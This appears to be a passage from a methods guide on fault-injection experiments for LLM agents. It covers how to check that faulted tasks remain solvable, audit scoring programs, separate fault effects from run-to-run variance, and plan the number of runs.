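| Server errors reject the first three changes | Try a fourth time |
| GitLab withdraws permission after a change has gone through | Nothing; the agent can't fully complete the task |

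A script would confirm, for example, that a fourth attempt fits within the limits of 16 model calls and 180 seconds per run.

The last fault is designed to make success impossible, and Gupta includes it in the main score. This affects the results for GPT-4o mini, which completed 142 of 216 runs with a neutral reminder and 124 of 216 with recovery advice. Both totals include 36 clean runs, all successful.

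| GPT-4o mini | Neutral reminder | Recovery advice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery over all five faults | 106 of 180 (58.9%) | 88 of 180 (48.9%) | 10.0 |
| Recovery over the four solvable faults | 106 of 144 (73.6%) | 88 of 144 (61.1%) | 12.5 |

Including the fault that is impossible to recover from lowers both recovery rates and makes the advice look less harmful. Someone who knows that recovery is impossible can correct for this, as in the second row. Without that check, the lower rates would look like the models' true ability.

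The most informative audit by script concerns a different kind of recovery. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), from the team that built UndoBench, studies whether agents that change their own prompts, settings and tools while they run can undo those changes, with no injected fault. For instance, an agent that raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds can restore the old value only if it saved that value first.

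The agents attempted 600 tasks and produced 197 changes that improved the agent but failed the undo test. A model then tried to repair the undo programs, using feedback from the failed tests, but fixed none of them. To find out whether the model caused the failures, the researchers wrote a deterministic program to construct an undo for each change. They ran it once with the commands the model had been allowed to use and once with a larger set.

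| Result of the audit | Changes |
|---|---|
| The program could undo the change with the original commands | 48 |
| It needed the larger set of commands | 143 |
| It failed with both | 6 |

The original commands could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing rules, but not files, network connections or the order of a chain of filters. For the 143 changes in the second row, the model almost certainly attempted something its commands could not do. The fair score for its repairs is therefore 0 of 48 rather than 0 of 197. This is weaker evidence of inability, because zero successes in 48 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, compared with about 1.5% for zero in 197.

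Both remedies worked where the audit predicted. More precise feedback raised the model's success on the 48 changes from 0 to 38. The larger set of commands let it undo 142 of the other 143 changes.

The researchers attribute the failures on the last six changes to shortcuts in their own audit program. They leave the six out of their comparisons and do not call them impossible. Researchers should always treat a failed script this way, because whoever wrote it may have missed something.

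The audit program also had information that no model received, including the exact state before each change, so its success proves only that an undo existed. The later successes on 38 and 142 changes are the evidence that a model could have found one with what it knew. Each undo also had to work in at least 19 of 20 varied starting states in each of two separate sets, so one lucky state could not make a change count as recoverable.

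Writing the scripts takes the most effort. With 100 tasks and nine fault conditions, there are 900 pairs to check. Many can share a script, since "repeat the failed call" covers most transient faults. Permanent faults and partial changes need more individual attention, and their designed routes are also the most likely to fail.

### What another agent's success proves

An experimenter who has already run several models can check, without new runs, which faulted tasks any of them solved. One genuine success proves that a successful path exists. If every model failed, the task may be impossible, or it may be too hard for those models.

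A solvable task can look impossible after too few attempts. Suppose each of seven models has a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, all seven fail with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. With thirty such attempts, the probability of all failing is about 4%.

In an earlier experiment with Gupta's server errors, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini completed none of their 192 runs, and GPT-4.1 completed 7 of 96. GPT-6.1 Sol later completed at least 17 runs with the same fault, so an experimenter who judged by the two mini models alone might have wrongly dropped it as impossible.

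The same ambiguity can arise without a fault. One UndoBench workflow never succeeded in a clean run, which Sah and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of verifying the pieces of a file. They report its conditional recovery rate as undefined instead of zero.

Zheng and colleagues used both kinds of evidence for the ToolRobustBench items whose tool results had lost some of the information needed to answer. They counted the items that at least one of their seven models solved, and a person judged how many were at least partly recoverable.

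| Level | Solved by at least one model | Judged at least partly recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 47.9% | 100% |
| Medium | 52.1% | 70% |
| Heavy | 2.1% | 35% |

At the light level, the person considered every item at least partly recoverable, yet no model solved more than half of them. Treating items that no model solved as impossible would therefore have discarded most of the light items. The models' successes also rose slightly from light to medium, while the share of items the person judged recoverable fell by 30 points.

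Both checks show a problem at the heavy level. ToolRobustBench has 48 items at each level for each kind of alteration, so 2.1% is one item. With at most one item solved, the average success of the seven models lies between 0.3% and 2.1%, too low to separate a good model from a poor one. The person judged that about two thirds of the items no longer contain enough information for even a partial recovery. The heavy level of this alteration mostly measures how much information the researchers removed, so it should not count as evidence that models handle heavy faults badly. It also lowers the 21.6% average success at the heavy level for all altered tool results.

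With so many impossible items, correcting for them changes the scores a great deal. In this invented example, two agents face 100 heavy items, of which 35 are recoverable:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Items solved | 10 | 20 |
| Success over all 100 items | 10% | 20% |
| Success over the 35 recoverable items | 29% | 57% |

Agent A scored only 10% overall, but it solved 10 of the 35 solvable items. Counting only those 35 items widens the gap between the agents from 10 points to 29.

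The corrected rate depends on the 35% estimate, which is uncertain. The percentages judged recoverable are consistent with a sample of 20 items per level. If that was the sample size, 35% is 7 of 20, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 57%, and Agent A's corrected rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 55%. The estimate also counts items that are only partly recoverable, so if scoring requires the complete answer, the share of solvable items is lower and the corrected rate is higher. Checking every heavy item with a script would avoid most of this uncertainty.

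A success can also be a lucky guess. A model asked whether a failed call is worth retrying has a 50% chance of being right even without the evidence it needs to decide. When a single success is the only proof that a task is solvable, the experimenter should read that run to check whether the model guessed.

### Telling the generator to keep tasks solvable

*AgentNoiseBench* relies on a weaker safeguard. A language model acts as a noise generator, rewriting user messages and tool results according to a system prompt. An optimisation procedure then adjusts that prompt to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, subject to a condition:

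θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1

Here θ is the prompt, x is the original message or result, G(x; θ) is the disturbed version, L is the drop in the performance of the reference agent A, and S equals 1 if the disturbed version is still solvable. The final prompt is the same for every model tested. The method description covers the purpose of S but not how to compute it, so it is unclear whether a program, a language model or a person judges solvability.

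This matters more than for faults drawn at random, because the search looks for the most damaging prompt and impossible tasks do the most damage. Suppose the search considers 1,000 prompts. Half keep the tasks solvable and lower the reference agent's success by at most 30 points, and the other half make the tasks impossible and lower it by 60 points. If S wrongly approves 2% of the impossible half, it passes 510 prompts, ten of which make the tasks impossible. A random draw from the 510 would pick one of those ten about 2% of the time, but the search would pick one every time, so even a small error rate in S can spoil the whole benchmark.

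The researchers found that failed tool calls did more harm than any other tool disturbance, and they reason that an agent can't infer the state of the outside world without the evidence a tool provides. If so, the task is solvable only when a retry or another tool can recover that evidence, and a condition on one disturbed message doesn't guarantee that.

Published success rates give a lower limit on the share of disturbed runs that were still solvable. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 81% of runs without noise and 61% with tool noise, so at least 61% of the disturbed runs were solvable. The other 39% may or may not have been solvable, and the failure rate was already about half that, 19%, without noise.

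A scoring rule can also make recovery impossible. *AgentNoiseBench* adds a strict measure that counts a run as successful only if the final result is right and noise did not mislead the agent at any step. An agent that believed a wrong hotel price, then noticed the mistake and corrected it before booking, would fail this measure even though it had recovered.

### Testing the scoring program

A scripted recovery and another agent's success count as proof only if the scoring program is right. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, who is not the first author of BENCH2ROBUST, found a case in which it was not. The audit concerned τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service tasks that grades an agent by the final state of a database. The error arose as follows:

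1. The agent finishes, and τ-bench records a fingerprint of the database.
2. The scoring function resets the database and carries out the reference solution to see what the right final state looks like.
3. It compares the two fingerprints and returns the correct verdict.
4. It leaves the database as the reference solution left it, without restoring the agent's version.
5. Chen's own program, which scored each run again after the session had ended, read this database and found the reference solution in it.

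At step 5, an agent that had done nothing would still pass the database check. The recorded labels showed 4,194 database passes across 4,320 runs, but only 2,883 runs passed when Chen replayed the agents' calls on a clean database. This correction lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's rate fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent came first.

Chen does not claim that τ-bench's own results are inflated, because τ-bench's runner uses the correct verdict from step 3 and doesn't read the database again. The error came from a side effect in τ-bench combined with a second reading in Chen's program. In a fault-injection experiment, the same mistake would make harmful faults look harmless, and every task would seem solvable because some agent appeared to have solved it.

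Chen proposes five rules about the state of the environment:

- Scoring a run must not change the state it grades.
- Scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which a program scores runs must not affect the verdicts.
- If the scoring program crashes partway, it must restore the state and report the error.
- After the session ends, the environment must still hold what the agent left, with no extra actions added.

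There are also tests with known answers. A run that does nothing must fail, and so must one that only states the right result without making the changes. The reference solution and a run that uses an accepted alternative spelling of a required output must both pass.

The first rule reveals the τ-bench problem, because one call to the scoring function changes the database. The do-nothing test would also have revealed it if Chen's program had scored that run the same way as the others.

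To test the checks, Chen put seven kinds of defect into scoring programs, such as always passing or restoring the state only when nothing goes wrong. The checks detected all seven kinds and 54 of the 57 individual variants, with no false alarms on the repaired program. But they didn't transfer to a second, independently written benchmark, because they depend on the benchmark providing certain operations, such as creating a fresh environment for a given task.

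A recovery experiment needs additional test cases with known answers, because faults cause wrong results that rarely occur in ordinary benchmarks. For example, a run may pay the airline twice but end with a single valid booking. Sah and colleagues ran 72 adversarial tests designed to make UndoBench's scoring return a wrong verdict.

Gupta wrote a second scoring program for AgentFaultBench that shares no scoring code with the first. Both gave the expected answer on 241 constructed cases, 32 of which had malformed or unavailable data, and they agreed on all 1,879 outcomes recorded in the main study. This is good evidence against mistakes in the scoring code, but it doesn't rule out errors in collecting the data, because both programs read the same saved observations. The results also depend heavily on what the scoring rule requires. In 318 of the 1,879 runs, the agent left the correct files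 and issue but failed the full requirements. All of these runs lacked a valid structured reply, and in most the agent had also skipped required reading. A scripted recovery that repaired only the files would fail in the same way.

### A procedure for a new experiment

1. Test the scoring program before anything else. An untouched environment and a run with a duplicate payment must fail, and the reference solution must pass. Score each one twice and confirm that neither the verdict nor the state changes.
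2. For each fault, write down the routes it leaves open and count the calls each one needs. If the tools are simulations, have a program list the routes.
3. Run a scripted recovery for each pair of task and fault, through the injection layer, with only the tools, permissions, information and step budget that the agent will have. If the faults are random, use the worst sequence the rules allow.
4. Label the pair solvable if the script passes. Label it impossible only if a full list of routes or a deliberate block shows that nothing can work. Label everything else unresolved.
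5. Repair or remove the unresolved pairs before testing any model, or keep them and report them separately.
6. Run the models, and read every success on a pair labelled impossible or unresolved. Each one reveals either a route the experimenter missed or an error in the scoring.
7. Report the number of pairs with each label at every severity level, and calculate recovery rates over the solvable pairs only.

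## Separating the fault's effect from chance

A script can show that a task is solvable after a fault, but an agent may still fail it for reasons unrelated to the fault. Language models behave differently from run to run, and an experimenter who ignores this will blame faults for failures that would have happened without them.

### Why two clean runs end differently

A model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones. One different word early in the London trip can lead to a different search, then a different hotel and a different total. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six agents ten times each, at two temperatures, on 500 software-repair tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Across ten runs with the same setup, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The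 variation remained at temperature 0 because the servers that run the models round numbers and group requests differently each time.

An agent's results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than its overall score does. Suppose an agent always completes 100 of 300 tasks, always fails another 100, and has a 50% chance of completing each of the rest. Two runs will disagree on about 50 tasks, but the overall score has a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, reports standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two models over three full repeats. Overall scores this steady are compatible with large variation on individual tasks.

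Kraishan scores single tasks, because he counts a run as recovered only if it ends in the same state as the model's own clean run. Clean runs agreed with each other 63.3% of the time (95% interval 53.1% to 73.2%). Agreement ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning to 41.7% for both DeepSeek models and the reasoning version of Qwen3. Some disagreements may be harmless, since two good runs that word a calendar entry differently would not match. Also, 23.2% of clean runs stopped at the limit of 15 tool calls, whatever point they had reached in the task.

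### Three faults that would have looked harmful

The table compares each fault with perfect recovery and with the agreement between clean runs.

| Fault | Recovery | Loss compared with 100% | Loss compared with 63.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 59.6% | 40.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Corrupted value | 60.4% | 39.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 40.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 60.1 points | 23.4 points |

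About six runs in ten failed with the missing tool, and about four in ten failed with each of the other faults. Without the baseline, a reader would attribute all of these failures to the faults. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery (95% interval 28.1% to 52.4%). Recovery with the other three faults was within ordinary variation, although the renamed parameter's effect became statistically significant when Kraishan also adjusted for the model. The results don't prove that timeouts are harmless, because with intervals this wide the experiment could easily have missed a loss of five points.

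The pooled baseline also hides differences between models, so each model needs its own. Over all four faults, Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning recovered in 68.3% of matched runs, about 16 points below its clean agreement. DeepSeek-V3 recovered in 42.1%, almost exactly its clean agreement. The runs behind these figures don't match perfectly, but the contrast is large. Faults apparently reduced agreement more for Haiku, which was consistent without them, than for DeepSeek-V3, which had little agreement to begin with.

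### Pairing clean and faulted runs

Running the same tasks with and without the fault removes some of the noise, because hard tasks tend to fail both times. In the invented experiment with 100 tasks, success fell from 80% to 44%. The standard error of that 36-point drop is 6.4 points if the analysis treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, and 5.6 points if it pairs the runs by task. Pairing therefore gives the same precision with about a quarter fewer runs.

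In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak recommends McNemar's test for paired pass-or-fail results. The test uses only the pairs in which the two runs disagree, here 40 losses and 4 gains. If the fault had no effect, these 44 pairs would split about evenly. Jarmak also describes rejecting one of her own pairings because one side had altered the code repository before the agent saw it. Clean runs should therefore pass through the same injection layer as the faulted runs, with the fault switched off.

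The conditional recovery rate is the success rate in faulted runs, counting only tasks that the agent completed in the clean run. In the main UndoBench study, Sah and colleagues found that two small Llama models succeeded in 83.54% of 2,880 clean runs and 39.03% of the paired faulted runs. Excluding the 474 pairs in which the agent failed even without a fault raised the success rate in faulted runs to 46.72%.

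Conditioning on clean success leaves fewer tasks, and probably easier ones. Under naive retry, 48 of 80 pairs remained for the workflow that changes a database's structure, while all 80 remained for the subscription renewal. One storage workflow had no clean successes, so it has no conditional rate, but it still counts in the unconditional rate that Sah and colleagues also publish.

Selecting tasks by one clean success also includes some that the agent completed by luck. Suppose an agent always completes half the tasks and has a 50% chance on each of the others. It succeeds in 75% of clean runs. If the experimenter reruns the tasks the agent completed, again with no fault, the agent succeeds on only 83% of them. A harmless fault would therefore have a conditional recovery rate of 83%. To correct for this, the experimenter can run each task cleanly twice, using the first run to select tasks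 and the second as the baseline.

### More tasks rather than more repeats

UndoBench has 12 test workflows, and each recovery method in the main study had 960 pairs. Idempotency keys beat naive retry by 10.72 points, with a 95% interval of 0.00 to 24.23. The study calculated this interval by resampling whole workflows, because 80 runs of one workflow mostly show how that workflow behaves. Treating the 802 pairs with a clean success as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 6 to 16 and made the advantage look secure.

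A standard formula shows how little the extra repeats add. If each of K tasks has m runs, the number of independent runs they are worth is about

K × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 12 tasks and ρ = 0.6, ten runs per task are worth about 19 independent runs, 80 are worth about 20, and no number of repeats can exceed 20.

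*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs each. The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. For the median model, unlimited repeats could narrow the interval by at most 14%. About 80% of the problems passed every time or failed every time.

The programming problems each needed a single answer, and agents' results probably vary more. Figures from Bjarnason and colleagues imply that, given five attempts at each task, one agent would succeed on some attempts and fail on others for about 37% of tasks, compared with 20% for the programming problems. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for agents, but two or three per task are probably enough to measure the variation before using the remaining runs on new tasks.

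*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) runs a single coding task 52 times for each combination it compares. This design shows how widely the results of one task can vary, but it can't be used to estimate a recovery rate across many tasks.

Chen and colleagues estimate the noise at about 5 to 7 points for their smallest task sets, which have 50 to 114 tasks. That is about one standard error for a single success rate, so even a 10-point gap on those sets could be chance. But faults lowered the success rate in 69 of their 70 combinations of model and task set, which chance is unlikely to explain. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which gained 6 points on 50 airline tasks, a difference of three tasks.

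### How many runs to plan

Suppose an experimenter wants to distinguish a 60% recovery rate from a 50% one. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent runs per condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

which gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. A slightly more exact version gives 388. The table uses that version, with nine conditions made of three positions and three severity levels.

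| Recovery rates to distinguish | Runs per condition | Runs for nine conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 42 | 378 |
| 60% and 40% | 97 | 873 |
| 60% and 50% | 388 | 3,492 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,534 | 13,806 |

Detecting a 10-point difference therefore takes about 3,500 runs per model in which the fault fired, not counting clean runs. If the fault fires in only 71% of runs, each condition needs about 550 runs. If the experimenter also keeps only tasks that succeeded in a clean run, and 80% did, each condition needs about 690.

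Pairing, which means using the same tasks in every condition, reduces the number of tasks needed. If a task's results in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 190 tasks per condition are enough. But pairing removes only the differences in task difficulty that the conditions share. In UndoBench, the benefit of idempotency keys ranged from 0 to 60 points across workflows, so pairing could not make up for having so few workflows.

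When the budget is too small, the first conditions to cut should be the four that change both position and severity from the reference fault. They show only whether position alters the effect of severity, and detecting that takes twice as many runs per condition as detecting a simple difference of the same size. The other five conditions need about 1,950 runs. A combination that earlier work suggests will matter, such as duration and visibility in ToolMaze, should be kept.

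Tests between neighbouring severity levels should be cut next, because small differences take the most runs to detect. The experimenter can keep the middle level and report its recovery rate without claiming that it differs from its neighbours. Dropping the level could hide the worst case, since a moderate fault sometimes does more harm than a severe one.

An experimenter who has to cut runs should cut clean runs last, because every fault condition is compared with them. The experimenter should also name the main comparison in advance, because nine conditions make 36 pairs, and at the 5% level about two pairs would look different by chance even if none of the conditions really differed.

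Jarmak advises choosing the target difference by asking what change would alter a decision. If a company would switch models only for a 10-point gain, it doesn't need to pay for enough runs to detect a 5-point gain. If the experiment can't detect a difference that matters, researchers should report that and not call the agents equal.

### When the same response keeps winning

Some researchers test which response to a failure works best, then check whether the same response wins again in new runs. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, compared this measure, called set agreement, with ordinary success. They took 12 saved failures from RecoveryBench, a benchmark built from failed command-line tasks. Three GPT-5.6 models continued from each failure by retrying, checking the current result or replacing the agent, with eight runs per action. The researchers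 used half of these runs to pick the best action, keeping ties, and the other half to measure how often it succeeded.

With one run per action in each comparison, the results were:

| Model | Both halves picked the same best actions | The chosen action succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.4% | 8.3% |

Luna's agreement came entirely from cases in which all three actions failed in both halves and so tied for best. Ranking the models by agreement gives the reverse of their ranking by success rate. Success rates are also a weak measure of skill, since 487 of the 864 runs failed because the model did not follow the required procedure.

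The researchers also prove that knowing only which action won each comparison isn't enough to determine success rates. Suppose two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time, and another two succeed 20% and 10% of the time. Swapping successes and failures changes the first pair's rates to 10% and 20%, which are the second pair's rates in reverse order. The stronger action therefore has the same chances of winning, losing and tying in both pairs. Both pairs also have the same 10-point gap, even though the first pair usually succeeds and the second usually fails.

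A second experiment used two separately drawn sets of 24 planning tasks. With one run per action, agreement and success now ranked the models in the same order: Sol, Terra, Luna. (The paper's text describes Sol's agreement as the lowest, but its published figures show the highest.) Set agreement is high both when everything fails and when everything succeeds, so it can rise or fall as success rises. Running each action more times also broke ties. On the second set, Terra's agreement fell from 40.4% to 8.3% as the runs per action rose from one to four, while its success stayed at about 76%.

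The models ranked in the same order by success on both sets of tasks. Always checking the current result scored slightly higher than picking a winner from a single run per action in all six combinations of model and task set. The success rates were less stable. For example, Luna's was 57.5% on one set and 72.7% on the other, although the actions and the scoring were the same.

Success rates from different studies are harder still to compare. The table lists results for temporary faults with a visible error.

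| Study | Models | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The agent completes the task | 12.4% |
| Kraishan | Six models | The run ends in the same state as the clean run | 59.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Four models | The agent gives the right answer | 60.0% |
| Sah and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, with automatic retries | The final state is right with no duplicates, given a clean success | 78.4% |
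| Zhu and colleagues | Nine models, warned about failures | The agent gets past the fault | 81.4% |

The range from 12% to 81% reflects different models, tasks, numbers of faults and definitions, so it can't be used to rank agents. Comparisons within a study carry over better to new settings. For example, Kraishan found that agents recovered less often from losing a tool than from a temporary error, and so did Zhu's group. The gap was about 20 percentage points in Kraishan's experiment and 43 in Zhu's, so its size in a new setting is uncertain.

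### A protocol and its naive control

Jarmak sets out a protocol for testing whether a system recovers. Adapted to agent experiments, it has these steps:

1. Write the claim before injecting anything. It names the fault, the outside state to protect, the expected next steps and the measurements that decide the result. For the London trip, the claim could be that after a lost payment confirmation the agent finds the booking, continues from call 10 and leaves one charge on the card.
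2. Run a clean control with the same tasks and settings.
3. Place the fault in the interval the claim concerns, and confirm from the log that it fired there.
4. Run a deliberately naive system that should fail.
5. Repeat the test in independent runs. If one run has several faults, keep the result for each in order, since a later fault may do more harm than an earlier one.
6. Record the software versions, settings and time limits with the result.

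The naive control tests the experiment itself. After any error, it restarts from the first step without checking what has already happened. On the London trip, it should buy two tickets whenever the payment went through but the confirmation was lost. If only one ticket appears, the injection layer may have blocked the payment, placed the fault too early or given the system information that a real agent would not have. Naive retry served much the same purpose in UndoBench, where it produced duplicates in all 400 runs on five workflows, as it should if the faults struck after the change. The control catches only gross mistakes in the experiment.

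Jarmak's demonstration passed all 13 checks after she killed a worker program during a task. She concludes only that the system passed those checks with that fault in that place.

The report should state the step budget because both faulted and clean runs can reach it. In Kraishan's experiment, 23.2% of clean runs reached the 15-call limit, compared with 24.8% to 31.7% of faulted runs, depending on the fault. The report should also distinguish planned faults from those that fired. Iannillo and colleagues found that runs with more fired faults did not score lower, probably because agents that kept calling tools encountered more faults while still producing partial answers. The number of fired faults therefore can't replace severity levels fixed in advance.

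The table shows an example report for an invented test of 400 trips, each run once at each of three severity levels. A real report should list the models, run dates and prompt wording alongside the table.

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Placement rule | Wrong price on the first call to the hotel-price tool, at a median of call 6 |
| Firing rate | 1,164 of 1,200 runs (97%) |
| Severity levels | Price too low by 5%, 25% or 90%, chosen before the main runs |
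| Faults per run | One planned, and never more than one fired |
| Solvability check | A script read the price again and finished all 1,200 cases in at most 13 calls |
| Step budget | 20 calls, which 6% of clean runs and 11% of faulted runs used up |
| Clean baseline | Two clean runs per trip, with 80% success and the same result on 84% of trips |
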